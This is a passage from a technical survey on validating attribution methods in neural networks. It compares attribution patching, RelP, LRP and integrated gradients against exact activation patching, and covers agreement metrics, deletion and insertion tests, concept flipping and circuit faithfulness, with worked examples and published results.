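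Both pairs of authors prefer the logit difference, but Heimersheim and Nanda describe a weakness in it. A patch that simply breaks the model pushes all the logits closer together. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted model starts out favouring the wrong name, so this damage looks like a partial recovery. In a noising experiment, it looks like the loss of an important component. Checking the two logits separately helps catch both errors.

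KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved from the original, is a reasonable metric for exact patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) explains why it fails for attribution patching in the noising direction. The divergence is zero on the unpatched run and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum there. Every gradient is therefore zero, and every component scores zero, however large its exact effect. RelP would fail in the same way, because its backward pass starts from the same zero gradient at the output.

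This matters when optimal ablation is the reference, because Li and Janson measured their effects with this kind of divergence. A workable compromise is to find the constants with the divergence, measure the exact effects with the logit difference, and compute the scores with those constants as the baseline.

### Direction and level of detail

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show that noising and denoising can find different components. Suppose that component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply their signals. Noising any one of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising A or B alone leaves the other corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C needs just one of the two signals, denoising finds all three components and noising finds only C.

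Denoising also tends to favour late components. An activation copied from the clean run already reflects that run's earlier layers, so restoring one late neuron can restore the behaviour even while the heads that feed it remain corrupted. Noising is therefore better suited to finding every component the behaviour depends on, and denoising to finding a small set that can restore it.

Differences in patching direction limit comparisons between published correlations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched corrupted activations into the original run, while the study of robot models discussed below patched original activations into the corrupted run, so their correlations measure agreement with different quantities.

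The number of layers patched at once also matters. Researchers who study factual recall have often patched several adjacent MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching such a window with the sum of the effects of patching each of its layers alone. Under the settings of the original work on factual recall, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Even perfect single-layer scores, summed over five layers, would have fallen 43% short of the joint effect at the peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

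Attribution scores can look more accurate than they are when they are tested on large units, because errors within a unit can cancel. If a method overestimates one neuron by 0.5 and underestimates its neighbour by 0.5, the score for the whole layer is still correct. Good agreement for MLP layers is therefore only weak evidence that the scores for their neurons are accurate. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large units and moving to smaller ones, and a tester who follows this advice has to repeat the comparison at each level.

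### Measures of agreement

Once the reference is fixed, the tester has to sum up how well the scores match it, and the usual summaries can disagree completely. Take five components with these values, with signs dropped:

| Component | Exact effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| E | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The scores get A nearly right and put the other four in exactly the wrong order.

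The **Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. Its numerator is the sum of the products of matching deviations from each list's mean, which is 62.7 here. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, 71.1 and 56.9. The result is 0.99. Component A contributes 50.5 of the 62.7, so the correlation mostly reflects the accurate score for A. Without A, the correlation would be −0.96.

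The **Spearman correlation** uses only the ranks. The ranks of the five components differ by 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 20. The correlation is therefore 1 − 6 × 20 / (5 × 24) = 0.

These scores are good enough for finding the most important component, but not for ranking all five. Spearman has the opposite weakness to Pearson. If the scores were 1.1 for A and exactly right for the other four, Spearman would be 1 even though A's score is too small by a factor of nine, while Pearson would drop to 0.62. Spearman also counts a swap between two negligible components as heavily as a swap at the top. In a model with thousands of components whose effects are close to zero, noise in their order can lower Spearman even when the top of the list is right.

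Doubling every score changes the **regression slope** but neither correlation. Here, the line that predicts the exact effects from the scores has a slope of 1.10, so an extra 1 in the score goes with an extra 1.10 in the exact effect. We can read the scores directly as changes in the metric only if the slope is near 1, the intercept is near 0 and there is little scatter around the line.

**Top-k overlap** is the fraction of the *k* components with the largest exact effects that are also among the *k* with the largest scores. Here it is one out of one for *k* = 1, but only one out of three for *k* = 3. Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both lists by the number in either list. For *k* = 3 that is one out of five, or 0.2.

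*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a **relative error on the largest effects**. This measure averages the absolute errors of the scores for the five components with the largest exact effects, then divides by the range of the exact effects. In the example, the average error is 0.68 and the range is 9.9, so the relative error is 6.9%. The measure is sensitive to size and ignores the many components with negligible effects. But because it divides by the range, one huge effect can make the other errors look small, as with B, whose score is wrong by 90% of its own effect.

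Finally, the tester can set a threshold and count **missed components**, those with large exact effects but small scores. With a threshold of 0.8 for both lists, A, B and C meet the threshold on exact effect, and A, D and E meet it on score, so the scores miss two of the three important components, B and C. This count matters most to someone who uses scores to choose which components to examine further, because a later exact test can rule out D and E but won't include B and C.

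| Measure | Value in the example | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.99 | Checking the largest effects | One component can decide the result |
| Spearman | 0 | Checking the whole order | Negligible components count as much as large ones |
| Slope | 1.10 | Checking the scale | Scatter distorts it |
| Overlap, k = 3 | 1 of 3 | Choosing a shortlist | Ignores sizes |
| Relative error, five largest | 6.9% | Reading scores as amounts | One large effect sets the scale |
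| Missed, threshold 0.8 | 2 of 3 | Making sure nothing is left out | Depends on the threshold |

Two lists of absolute values can agree perfectly even if a method predicts that removing a component will help when removing it actually does harm. It is safer to compare signed values first and count the sign disagreements. The tester should also compute each measure separately for heads and MLP layers. If MLP layers tend to have much larger effects than heads, any method that captures this difference will get a high correlation when the two are pooled.

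A single correlation doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives 95% intervals from 1,000 paired bootstrap resamples. A bootstrap recomputes the measure on random resamples of the data, and a paired bootstrap uses the same resamples for both methods, so an unusually easy or hard set of examples doesn't favour either.

### Correlations in published comparisons

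Syed and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in 2023, on the task of completing a Python function's documentation. They chose this task because its model is small enough to patch every edge exactly. The R² between the edges' scores and their exact effects was 0.27, so the Pearson correlation, its square root, was about 0.52.

Syed and colleagues also reported a slope of 0.531 and concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope alone doesn't support that. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the spread of the exact effects to the spread of the scores. With a correlation of 0.52, a slope of 0.531 means that the two spreads were almost equal. Fitting the line in the other direction would give a slope of about 0.51, and the same reasoning would suggest that attribution patching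 halves the effects. They did find real overestimates for a group of outlying edges, which they checked individually.

Syed and colleagues' edge scores were useful despite the weak correlation. They tested how well automatic methods could recover circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand for three tasks. Edge attribution patching did best on two of the three, ahead of ACDC, a much slower search that uses exact patching. A method can thus find many of the right edges even if it estimates their effects poorly. The hand-made circuits are imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so recovering them is weaker evidence than agreement with interventions.

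Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a larger comparison when they introduced RelP, which replaces attribution patching's gradient with LRP's coefficient. They computed exact effects, AtP scores and RelP scores for eight models on their 100 indirect-object pairs, with the logit difference as the metric. The Pearson correlations with the exact effects were:

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
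|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
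| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was already very close to the exact effects. The largest improvement was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. Both methods did much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP's correlations there were 0.55 to 0.62, so a linear fit to its scores accounts for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the exact effects.

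These results are a good reason to try RelP first, but the comparison with exact patching covers only one task, with sentences from three similar templates. The only measure of agreement is Pearson correlation, and the MLP results may be an instance of the five-component problem. According to Zhang and Nanda, the first MLP layer has a large influence on GPT-2's output whatever the task. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that on this layer in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching does badly and RelP does well. Much of the increase from 0.195 to 0.992 in that model could therefore come from this one layer. A Spearman correlation, or a Pearson correlation without the first layer, would show whether it does.

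The authors also summed the scores over the hidden dimensions, so each number describes a whole vector, such as the output of an MLP layer, and errors in different dimensions can cancel. The correlations therefore don't show that RelP gives accurate scores to single neurons or sparse autoencoder latents. In a separate experiment, the authors used latents to build circuits, but that tests whole sets of latents (see "Ablation curves and concept flipping"). The correlations also don't test LRP's rules for attention, since the authors used none of them. The authors suggest that a better choice of rules might help with attention outputs, where RelP improved least.

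*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* later applied RelP to six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. It mainly compared RelP with EAP-IG, not with exact effects. On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks.

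The low agreement limits how accurate both methods can be. If two lists each have a correlation of *c* with a third, whether computed on values or ranks, their correlation with each other must be at least 2c² − 1. Where RelP and EAP-IG have a rank correlation of 0.36, at least one of them has a rank correlation of at most about 0.82 with the exact effects, though we can't tell which from this figure. Some of the disagreement may come from the order of unimportant components, but circuits built from the top 10% also overlap little, so it isn't confined to them. Finding out which method is closer to the exact effects on these tasks would require exact patching on a few hundred components, which is feasible at this size.

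*When Attribution Patching Lies* compares attribution patching with exact effects on a wider range of models, from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. It scores attention heads in all of them and single neurons in some. It also uses a theory of the error to predict where attribution patching should do well. On the indirect-object task, it predicted a small error for GPT-2 and a large one for Pythia-410M. The attention results of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues are consistent with this prediction, with correlations of 0.979 in GPT-2 Small and 0.879 in Pythia-410M. The section "Running a full test and correcting unreliable scores" gives the measured errors.

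*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares attribution patching with exact patching outside language models, in two models that control robots. Each model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing them with more general terms, reversing directions such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the instruction. They then patched clean activations into the corrupted run after the attention step of each layer. Their metric was the model's training loss, the squared error of its predicted movement against a recorded demonstration.

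Attribution patching matched the exact effects closely in GR00T N1.7 (Pearson correlation 0.946, Spearman correlation 0.972) but poorly in π0.5 (0.089 and 0.097). For reversed directions in π0.5, it predicted the wrong sign. In four layers it gave values between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between −0.05 and −0.35.

The wrong sign explains at most part of the failure. When Wulff and Cangelosi left out the reversed directions, the Pearson correlation was still only 0.097, and the Spearman correlation rose to 0.251. The scores were still a poor guide to the size of the effects and at best a weak guide to their order. The two models differ in how the language part feeds the movement part, but they also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this study which difference matters.

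Wulff and Cangelosi ran exact patching only on a subset of layers, which they describe as layers that attribution patching had identified. This check can expose scores that are too high but not layers that attribution patching missed, because it doesn't measure those layers' exact effects. Many such checks share this limitation.

### What a high correlation licenses

A high Pearson correlation justifies using the scores to find the largest effects under the conditions of the test, but not treating the smaller scores as estimates of effect size. In the five-component example, a correlation of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of about 0.6 around the best-fitting line, which is larger than the effects of D and E and close to that of C. To rank components of middling importance, the tester needs a high Spearman correlation among those components, or good overlap at the *k* that will be used.

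Agreement in one model also may not carry over to another, even a closely related one. On the same task and with the same architecture, attribution patching's correlation with exact patching for attention outputs was 0.979 in GPT-2 Small and 0.961 in GPT-2 Medium, but 0.461 in GPT-2 Large. Validating the method on the two smaller models would not have revealed this drop. Running exact patching on some of a new model's components, including a random sample of those with low scores, is therefore a better safeguard than citing a correlation from another model.

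Rezaei Jafari and colleagues define both exact effects and scores as averages over all the sentence pairs. If attribution patching overestimates a head's effect on half of the sentences and underestimates it by as much on the other half, the averages agree perfectly even though the score for every individual sentence is wrong. A correlation between averages therefore supports claims about how the model handles the task, but testing a claim about one sentence requires exact effects from that sentence.

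## Ablation curves and concept flipping

Exact effects are measured one component at a time. A deletion test removes components cumulatively, in order of score, and tracks how fast the metric falls. It doesn't need the exact effect of any single component, so it stays practical for layers with thousands of channels or latents. But it uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if a method's scores were all ten times too large.

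### Deletion and insertion

To draw a deletion curve, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Score every component in a layer on one input.
2. Rank the components, starting with the one whose removal should lower the metric most.
3. Run the model with nothing removed and record the metric.
4. Remove the first component, rerun the model and record the metric again. Then remove the second while the first stays removed, and continue down the list.
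5. Repeat this for many inputs, average the curves and compute the area under the average.

LRP relevances and attribution patching scores have opposite signs, so relevances are sorted from highest to lowest and attribution patching scores from lowest to highest.

If the metric takes the values m_0, m_1, …, m_K over K removals, the area is

Area = (m_0 + m_1)/2 + (m_1 + m_2)/2 + … + (m_{K−1} + m_K)/2

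A small area under the curve means the metric fell early, which counts in favour of the ranking. Some papers instead report the area between the curve and its starting level, which is K · m_0 minus the area under the curve. A larger value is then better. Dreyer and colleagues do this for concept flipping. Readers comparing two papers should check which convention each uses.

An insertion test starts with every component in the layer removed and restores them from the top of the same ranking. A good ranking gives a steep rise and a large area under the curve. After *k* steps, deletion has removed the top *k* components, while insertion has restored only those *k*. The two tests therefore run the model on different sets of components, so a method can rank well on one test and poorly on the other.

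Each step takes one forward pass per input. A full curve for a layer of 512 channels takes 513 passes per input, so experimenters often remove several channels at a time or stop early.

### Accurate scores can lose a deletion test

Suppose a model has three components, *a*, *b* and *c*, all with an activation of 1, and the metric is

m = 0.4c + a + b − ab

Removing a component sets it to zero. The metric starts at 1.4. Components *a* and *b* can replace each other, because a + b − ab equals 1 as long as either of them is 1. Removing either one alone therefore has an exact effect of 0, while removing *c* has an exact effect of −0.4. Attribution patching estimates all three effects correctly. The gradient is 1 − b for *a* and 1 − a for *b*, and both are 0 at the original activations.

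Integrated gradients gives different scores along a joint path, which moves all three components from 1 to 0 together. When they are all at level *t*, the gradient for *a* is 1 − t, which averages 0.5 over the path. The scores are −0.5 for *a*, −0.5 for *b* and −0.4 for *c*. They add up to −1.4, the effect of removing all three, but the scores for *a* and *b* are wrong as estimates of the effect of removing each one alone.

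The exact effects rank *c* first, and the joint-path scores rank it last. With ties broken alphabetically, the deletion curves are:

| Components removed | Order from exact effects: c, a, b | Order from joint-path IG: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Area | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Integrated gradients wins the deletion test because its area is smaller. A method can therefore match exact patching perfectly and still lose a deletion test. The method that matches exact patching also loses the insertion test here, where a larger area is better. Its order restores *c*, *a* and *b* in turn, which gives 0, 0.4, 1.4 and 1.4, with an area of 2.5. Restoring *a*, *b* and *c* gives 0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4, with an area of 2.7.

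Remeasuring the exact effects after every removal would not help. Removing *c* does the most damage when all three components are in place, so a step-by-step search would also start with *c* and get an area of 2.7.

The winner also depends on the number of removals. After one removal, the areas are 1.2 for the exact ranking and 1.4 for integrated gradients. After two, they are 2.2 and 2.3. The exact ranking stays ahead until the last removal, when integrated gradients overtakes it. A tester who chooses the number of removals after seeing the curves can therefore choose which method wins.

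The outcome also depends on the coefficient of *c*. If it is *k* instead of 0.4, the areas are 2.5 + 0.5k for the order that starts with *c* and 1.5 + 2.5k for the order that starts with *a*. They are equal at k = 0.5, which is also the value above which integrated gradients ranks *c* first. The joint path always gives the order with the smaller area in this small model, because it shares credit between *a* and *b* (see "Where the methods disagree about components that act together"), but this is not guaranteed in larger models.

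The two rankings are useful for different purposes. Component *c* is the best place to start when changing only one component, but removing *a* and *b* does the most damage of any pair, leaving 0.4 of the metric instead of 1.0.

### Choosing a ranking

The experimenter can rank components separately for each input or use one ranking for a whole class. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tried both on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. For the per-image ranking, they scored a sparse autoencoder's latents on each image and deleted that image's top latents. For the class-average ranking, they averaged the scores over a class's 50 images and deleted the same top latents from all of them.

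Per-image ranking tests an explanation of one output, while class-average ranking tests a more general claim, such as that the model relies on a certain latent to recognise zebras. Averaging smooths out noise in the individual scores, but it can hide a latent that matters a great deal for a few images. Using the same images to score the latents and test the ranking, as the CLIP study did, may make the result look better than it would on new images from the class.

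When Dreyer and colleagues averaged CLIP scores over 500 random images instead of images of the right class, every method that depended on those images did much worse. The best method was then the logit lens, which compares a latent's direction with the text and uses no images.

Another choice is whether to rank components by signed or absolute scores. If three components contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a metric that is their sum, the metric starts at 2. Removing them in signed order (3, 1, −2) takes the metric to −1, −2 and then 0. Removing them in absolute order (3, −2, 1) takes it to −1, 1 and then 0. The absolute ranking gives a worse deletion curve because removing the −2 raises the metric, even though both rankings use accurate scores. Signed ranking suits a test of which components support an output. Absolute ranking suits a search for every component that affects the output, including those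 that work against it, but a tester should then not judge the ranking by how low the metric goes.

### Baselines and unnatural activations

A deletion curve means little without a baseline, since removing enough components will ruin any model. Removing components in random order provides a baseline by showing how much damage removal does when the attribution scores play no part. The random order has to be limited to components that are active on the input. The sparse autoencoder in the CLIP study had 30,000 latents, of which at most 64 were active on any image. A random order over all 30,000 would mostly remove latents that were already zero, so any method that could recognise an active latent would look good by comparison. Dreyer and colleagues therefore drew their random order from the active latents.

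Ranking by activation alone is a more demanding baseline. It uses no gradient and no information about the output, so if a method can't beat it, tracing effects through the rest of the model has shown no benefit. In two of the larger CLIP models, ranking by activation gave odd results at the first deletion or insertion step. Dreyer and colleagues infer that some strongly active latents contribute nothing to the output or even work against it.

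Removal can also put the model in a state that no real input would produce. The metric may then fall because the later layers can't handle the unusual activations, not because they have lost information they needed. The severity of this problem depends partly on the component. A sparse autoencoder latent is zero on most inputs, so setting one to zero is a fairly ordinary change. Setting a hundred channels of an image network to zero at once is less ordinary, and an insertion test begins with an entire layer at zero, so the first part of its curve is measured where the model's behaviour is least normal.

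If ablating components in random order also makes the metric collapse within a few steps, unnatural activations may cause much of the drop. The experimenter can then repeat the test with another replacement value, such as the mean (see "Measuring agreement with exact activation patching"). If the attribution methods then rank differently, the first result depended on using zero as the replacement value.

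### Concept flipping in image networks

In their 2022 study of concept flipping, Dreyer and colleagues ranked channels and set them to zero in two segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image (UNet and DeepLabV3+), and two detectors, which draw boxes around objects (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6). They measured the class logit of one predicted box for the detectors and the mean logit over the predicted mask for the segmentation models. They used 100 randomly chosen predictions and about 20 layers per model, and averaged the areas over the layers.

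They compared plain gradients and activations with three LRP rules: the ε-rule, the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule, which gives relevance only to positive contributions. In the earlier example of inputs that contribute 4 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 3, the ε-rule gives them almost exactly 4 and −1. The γ-rule with a common setting of 0.25 gives 3.75 and −0.75, and the z⁺-rule gives 3 and 0. The shares add up to 3 in each case, but opposing contributions grow less under the γ-rule and z⁺-rule as the backward pass goes through many layers.

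Each cell in the table gives the flipping score first and the insertion score second. Higher is better for both.

| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| LRP, z⁺-rule | 4.57 / 4.96 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.85 / 2.46 | 1.20 / 1.65 |
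| Plain gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

No method was best in every case. In the concept flipping tests, the ε-rule performed best on both YOLO models, the γ-rule on UNet and the plain gradient on DeepLabV3+. The two activation rankings came last in these tests on all four models, usually by a wide margin. An activation shows that a feature is present somewhere in the image, but the most active channels may respond to a rider when the detection being explained is the horse.

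The insertion results are less clear for YOLOv6. Mean activation scored 1.35, ahead of the plain gradient at 1.19 and almost level with the ε-rule at 1.37. The ε-rule had the best flipping score on this model. If a paper reported only one of the two tests, its recommendation would depend on which one.

The averages hide large differences between layers. Dreyer and colleagues attribute these differences to shortcut connections, which let information skip some layers, so that flipping channels in a skipped layer has little effect however the channels are ranked. The overall scores are also reported without margins of error, so the γ-rule's small lead over the gradient on UNet (4.90 against 4.81) may not be meaningful.

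The shape of the curves is at least as informative as the areas. The plain gradient and the ε-rule often gave the steepest change at the beginning, but the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule often did better once many channels had been removed. Dreyer and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient at the original state is still a fair guide when only a few channels are missing, but the gradient may be quite different after many removals. The smoother rules filter out some of the noise and so better indicate which channels matter over a larger change.

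So the best score depends on how many components the tester plans to remove. A tester who wants a shortlist of ten channels should look at the first ten steps, not the area under the full curve. The three-component example shows the same dependence with different methods.

The study also used flipping to test whether YOLOv6 relies on dogs to detect frisbees, because channels that respond to dogs had high relevance in frisbee detections. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in images that also contained a dog, but did not change it significantly in images without one. The images without dogs serve as a control, because general damage to the model should have lowered the logit there too. Dreyer and colleagues also painted a dog out of one image, and the model then missed the frisbee.

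### Flipping concepts in the input

Painting out the dog changes the input instead of a hidden activation. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) test all their concepts this way in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. They define a concept as a set of directions in the last hidden layer, so one concept can involve many channels. They assign each image region to the concept that is most active there, which turns every concept into a mask over the image. They then remove the masked regions in order of relevance, fill the holes with an inpainting algorithm and measure the classifier's accuracy.

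This keeps the model closer to natural inputs than grey patches or zeroed layers would. They avoided the insertion test because it starts with almost the whole image missing and would need much better inpainting. But masks test the hidden concept less directly. If the "fur" region also contains an ear, masking the region removes both, and it also affects every layer before the concept. A steep curve shows that the region matters to the model, but showing that the model uses the fur there requires changing the fur without changing the ear.

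Mask size is another problem, because a large mask destroys more of the image than a small one. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed instead of the number of concepts. Even then, the steepest possible curve would come from a method that put the whole object into one concept, which would give no more insight than an ordinary heatmap. In their test on a ResNet50 with ten ImageNet classes, two methods that force concepts to be at right angles to each other did put the whole object into one concept. Removing the first concept lowered accuracy, which then stayed flat as more were removed. Of the other methods, their own had the steepest decline.

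Inside the network, the same concepts have an exact solution. Only averaging over positions and a linear classifier follow the last hidden layer of this model. Vielhaben and colleagues split the averaged activation vector φ into one part per concept, φ = φ¹ + φ² + …, plus a remainder that no concept covers. With the classifier's weights *w* for the class, the relevance of concept *l* is

r_l = φˡ · w

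and the relevances, together with that of the remainder, add up to the logit apart from a constant bias. Deleting part φˡ from the hidden layer therefore lowers the logit by exactly r_l, whatever else the experimenter has already deleted. The single-component and set questions have the same answer here, and ranking by relevance gives the steepest possible curve for the logit. This doesn't carry over to flipping masks in the input, because the earlier layers are far from linear.

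### When the concepts differ as well as the scores

Many concept methods choose their own components. CRAFT, for example, uses non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions with positive weights, and treats each direction as a concept. When a deletion test compares CRAFT with another method, the result therefore depends on both the directions and their ranking. If one method does better, the experimenter can't tell from the result whether it found better concepts or ranked them better.

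*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, LAD, with CRAFT and two similar methods, ICE and FACE, on 500 ImageNet classes in a ResNet34. LAD gets concept names such as "pointy ears" from a language model, uses CLIP to estimate where each concept appears in the image, and finds directions in the classifier that fit those locations. Higher values are better in both tests.

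| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |

LAD did best on insertion and FACE did best on deletion, as they also did on a dataset of scenes. Akash and colleagues argue that FACE does better on deletion because it fits its directions to the classifier's output, so it can pick up anything that affects the decision, even if people could not name it.

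The scores also depend on the concepts. When the algorithm learned the locations instead of taking them from CLIP, the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, while the insertion score fell only from 0.973 to 0.942. Increasing the number of concepts per class from 10 to 100 raised the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.956. A fair comparison therefore requires the same number of concepts for each method, and the main comparison used 25 for all four.

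A test can also fail to distinguish between methods. On photographs of the retina, all four methods had an insertion score of 0.980, while their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 for ICE to 0.954 for LAD. The identical insertion scores are a ceiling effect, so they are not evidence that the methods are equally good.

To compare attribution scores alone, the experimenter has to fix the components first and change only the ranking.

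### Autoencoder latents in CLIP

In the CLIP study, Dreyer and colleagues tested every method on the same components, the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on the output vector of the last transformer block. They deleted the top ten latents one at a time on 5,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. The metric was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the image and the class name, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.

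They compared activation times gradient with ten-step integrated gradients, the logit lens, the logit lens times activation, activation alone and a random order. On the main model, ViT-L/14, they report that activation times gradient did best on both deletion and insertion. In their wider comparison of several CLIP models, integrated gradients and the logit lens times activation did about as well as activation times gradient on deletion, though the logit lens times activation often fell behind on insertion. Integrated gradients was generally ahead when they deleted more latents, and a random order was always worst.

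A single gradient does so well here because little of the model remains after these latents. The vector goes through one normalisation step and one linear projection before it is compared with the text. If the normalisation adds no bias, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the embedding's length, which cosine similarity ignores. The output then depends only on the direction of a sum, *u*, to which each latent adds its activation times a fixed vector.

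Write *y* for the cosine similarity before deletion. For one latent, let *s* be the length of its contribution divided by the length of *u*, *p* the cosine between its direction and *u*, and *q* the cosine between its direction and the text. The last of these is its logit lens score. The derivation by Dreyer and colleagues then amounts to

activation × gradient = s(q − p·y)

The logit lens leaves out *s*, so it ignores how strongly the latent is active. It also leaves out the correction p·y, which accounts for the change in the length of *u*. The exact loss from deleting the latent is

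y − (y − s·q) / √(1 − 2sp + s²)

where the square root is the new length of *u* relative to the old one. This length is the only source of error in the gradient score. With invented values of y = 0.3, p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, a latent with s = 0.2 has a score of 0.062 and an exact effect of 0.071 in size, so the score is about 12% too small. With s = 0.5, the values are 0.155 and 0.197, and the error grows to about 21%.

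No later activation function or attention step could make the gradient vanish while a large change remained possible. Integrated gradients can still correct for the changing length, and this should matter more as the experimenter deletes more latents, which fits the pattern Dreyer and colleagues found. For latents in an early layer, the later attention heads and MLPs would add other kinds of error, so the result is a weak reason to skip integrated gradients there.

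### Circuit faithfulness in language models

Language-model researchers usually keep a small set of components and remove everything else. **Circuit faithfulness** is the share of the metric that the retained set, or circuit, preserves:

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the metric with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the metric of the full model, and m(∅) is the metric with every component removed. An F of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and an F of 0 means it does no better than the model with every component removed. Plotting F against size for increasingly large circuits, built from the top of a ranking, gives an insertion curve on a standard scale.

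The companion measure, **completeness**, is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. Despite the name, a good circuit has a completeness score near 0, because removing it should leave nothing that can do the task. The three-component example shows why both measures are necessary. The circuit of *a* and *c* has a metric of 1.4, so its faithfulness is 1. But *b* alone has a metric of 1.0, so the completeness score is 0.71, which means the circuit leaves out a component that could produce most of the behaviour.

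Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used these measures to compare RelP with integrated gradients in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They took the task and the sparse autoencoders from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, which had used integrated gradients. The model had to match a verb to its subject. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, "like" is right and "likes" is wrong. The metric was the difference between the probabilities of the two verb forms. They kept every latent whose score passed a threshold, set the others to their means, and measured faithfulness on sentences they had not used for scoring.

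RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat more faithful when the components were neurons or when the autoencoders' error terms for attention and MLP layers were removed. Since RelP takes far fewer passes, this is good evidence that it can save compute on this task, but the comparison covers one small model and three types of sentence.

The choice of component had a much larger effect than the choice of score. About 100 autoencoder latents were enough to explain most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But removing the error terms in the residual stream badly damaged performance, so part of the behaviour depends on information the autoencoders don't capture.

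Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. This affects how to summarize a faithfulness curve in one number. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 test suite for circuit methods, measures both the area under the curve, which is larger for circuits that do the task better, and the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave more like the full model.

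Which ranking scores better can depend on which of the two areas is used. For example, if three components contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a metric of 2, a signed ranking gives circuits of one, two and three components with faithfulness 1.5, 2 and 1, while an absolute ranking gives 1.5, 0.5 and 1. Averaged over the three sizes, the signed ranking does better on the first area, with higher faithfulness (1.5 against 1.0), but the absolute ranking does better on the second, with a smaller distance from 1 (0.33 against 0.5).

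### Pruning as evidence

Pruning removes components from the bottom of a ranking to make a model smaller, and a good ranking should allow many removals before performance suffers. *Attribution-Guided Pruning*, a 2025 paper by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, uses LRP to produce this ranking. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite it as evidence that LRP can help compress language models and find circuits. However, successful pruning is mainly evidence that the lower end of a ranking is correct, because a method could put the most important components in the wrong order and still identify those the model can do without.

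Exact single effects can be a poor guide to pruning. In the three-component example, *a* and *b* both have an exact effect of zero, so pruning every component with no effect would remove both and lower the metric from 1.4 to 0.4. Pruning by joint-path integrated gradients would remove *c* first, which would lower the metric only to 1.0.

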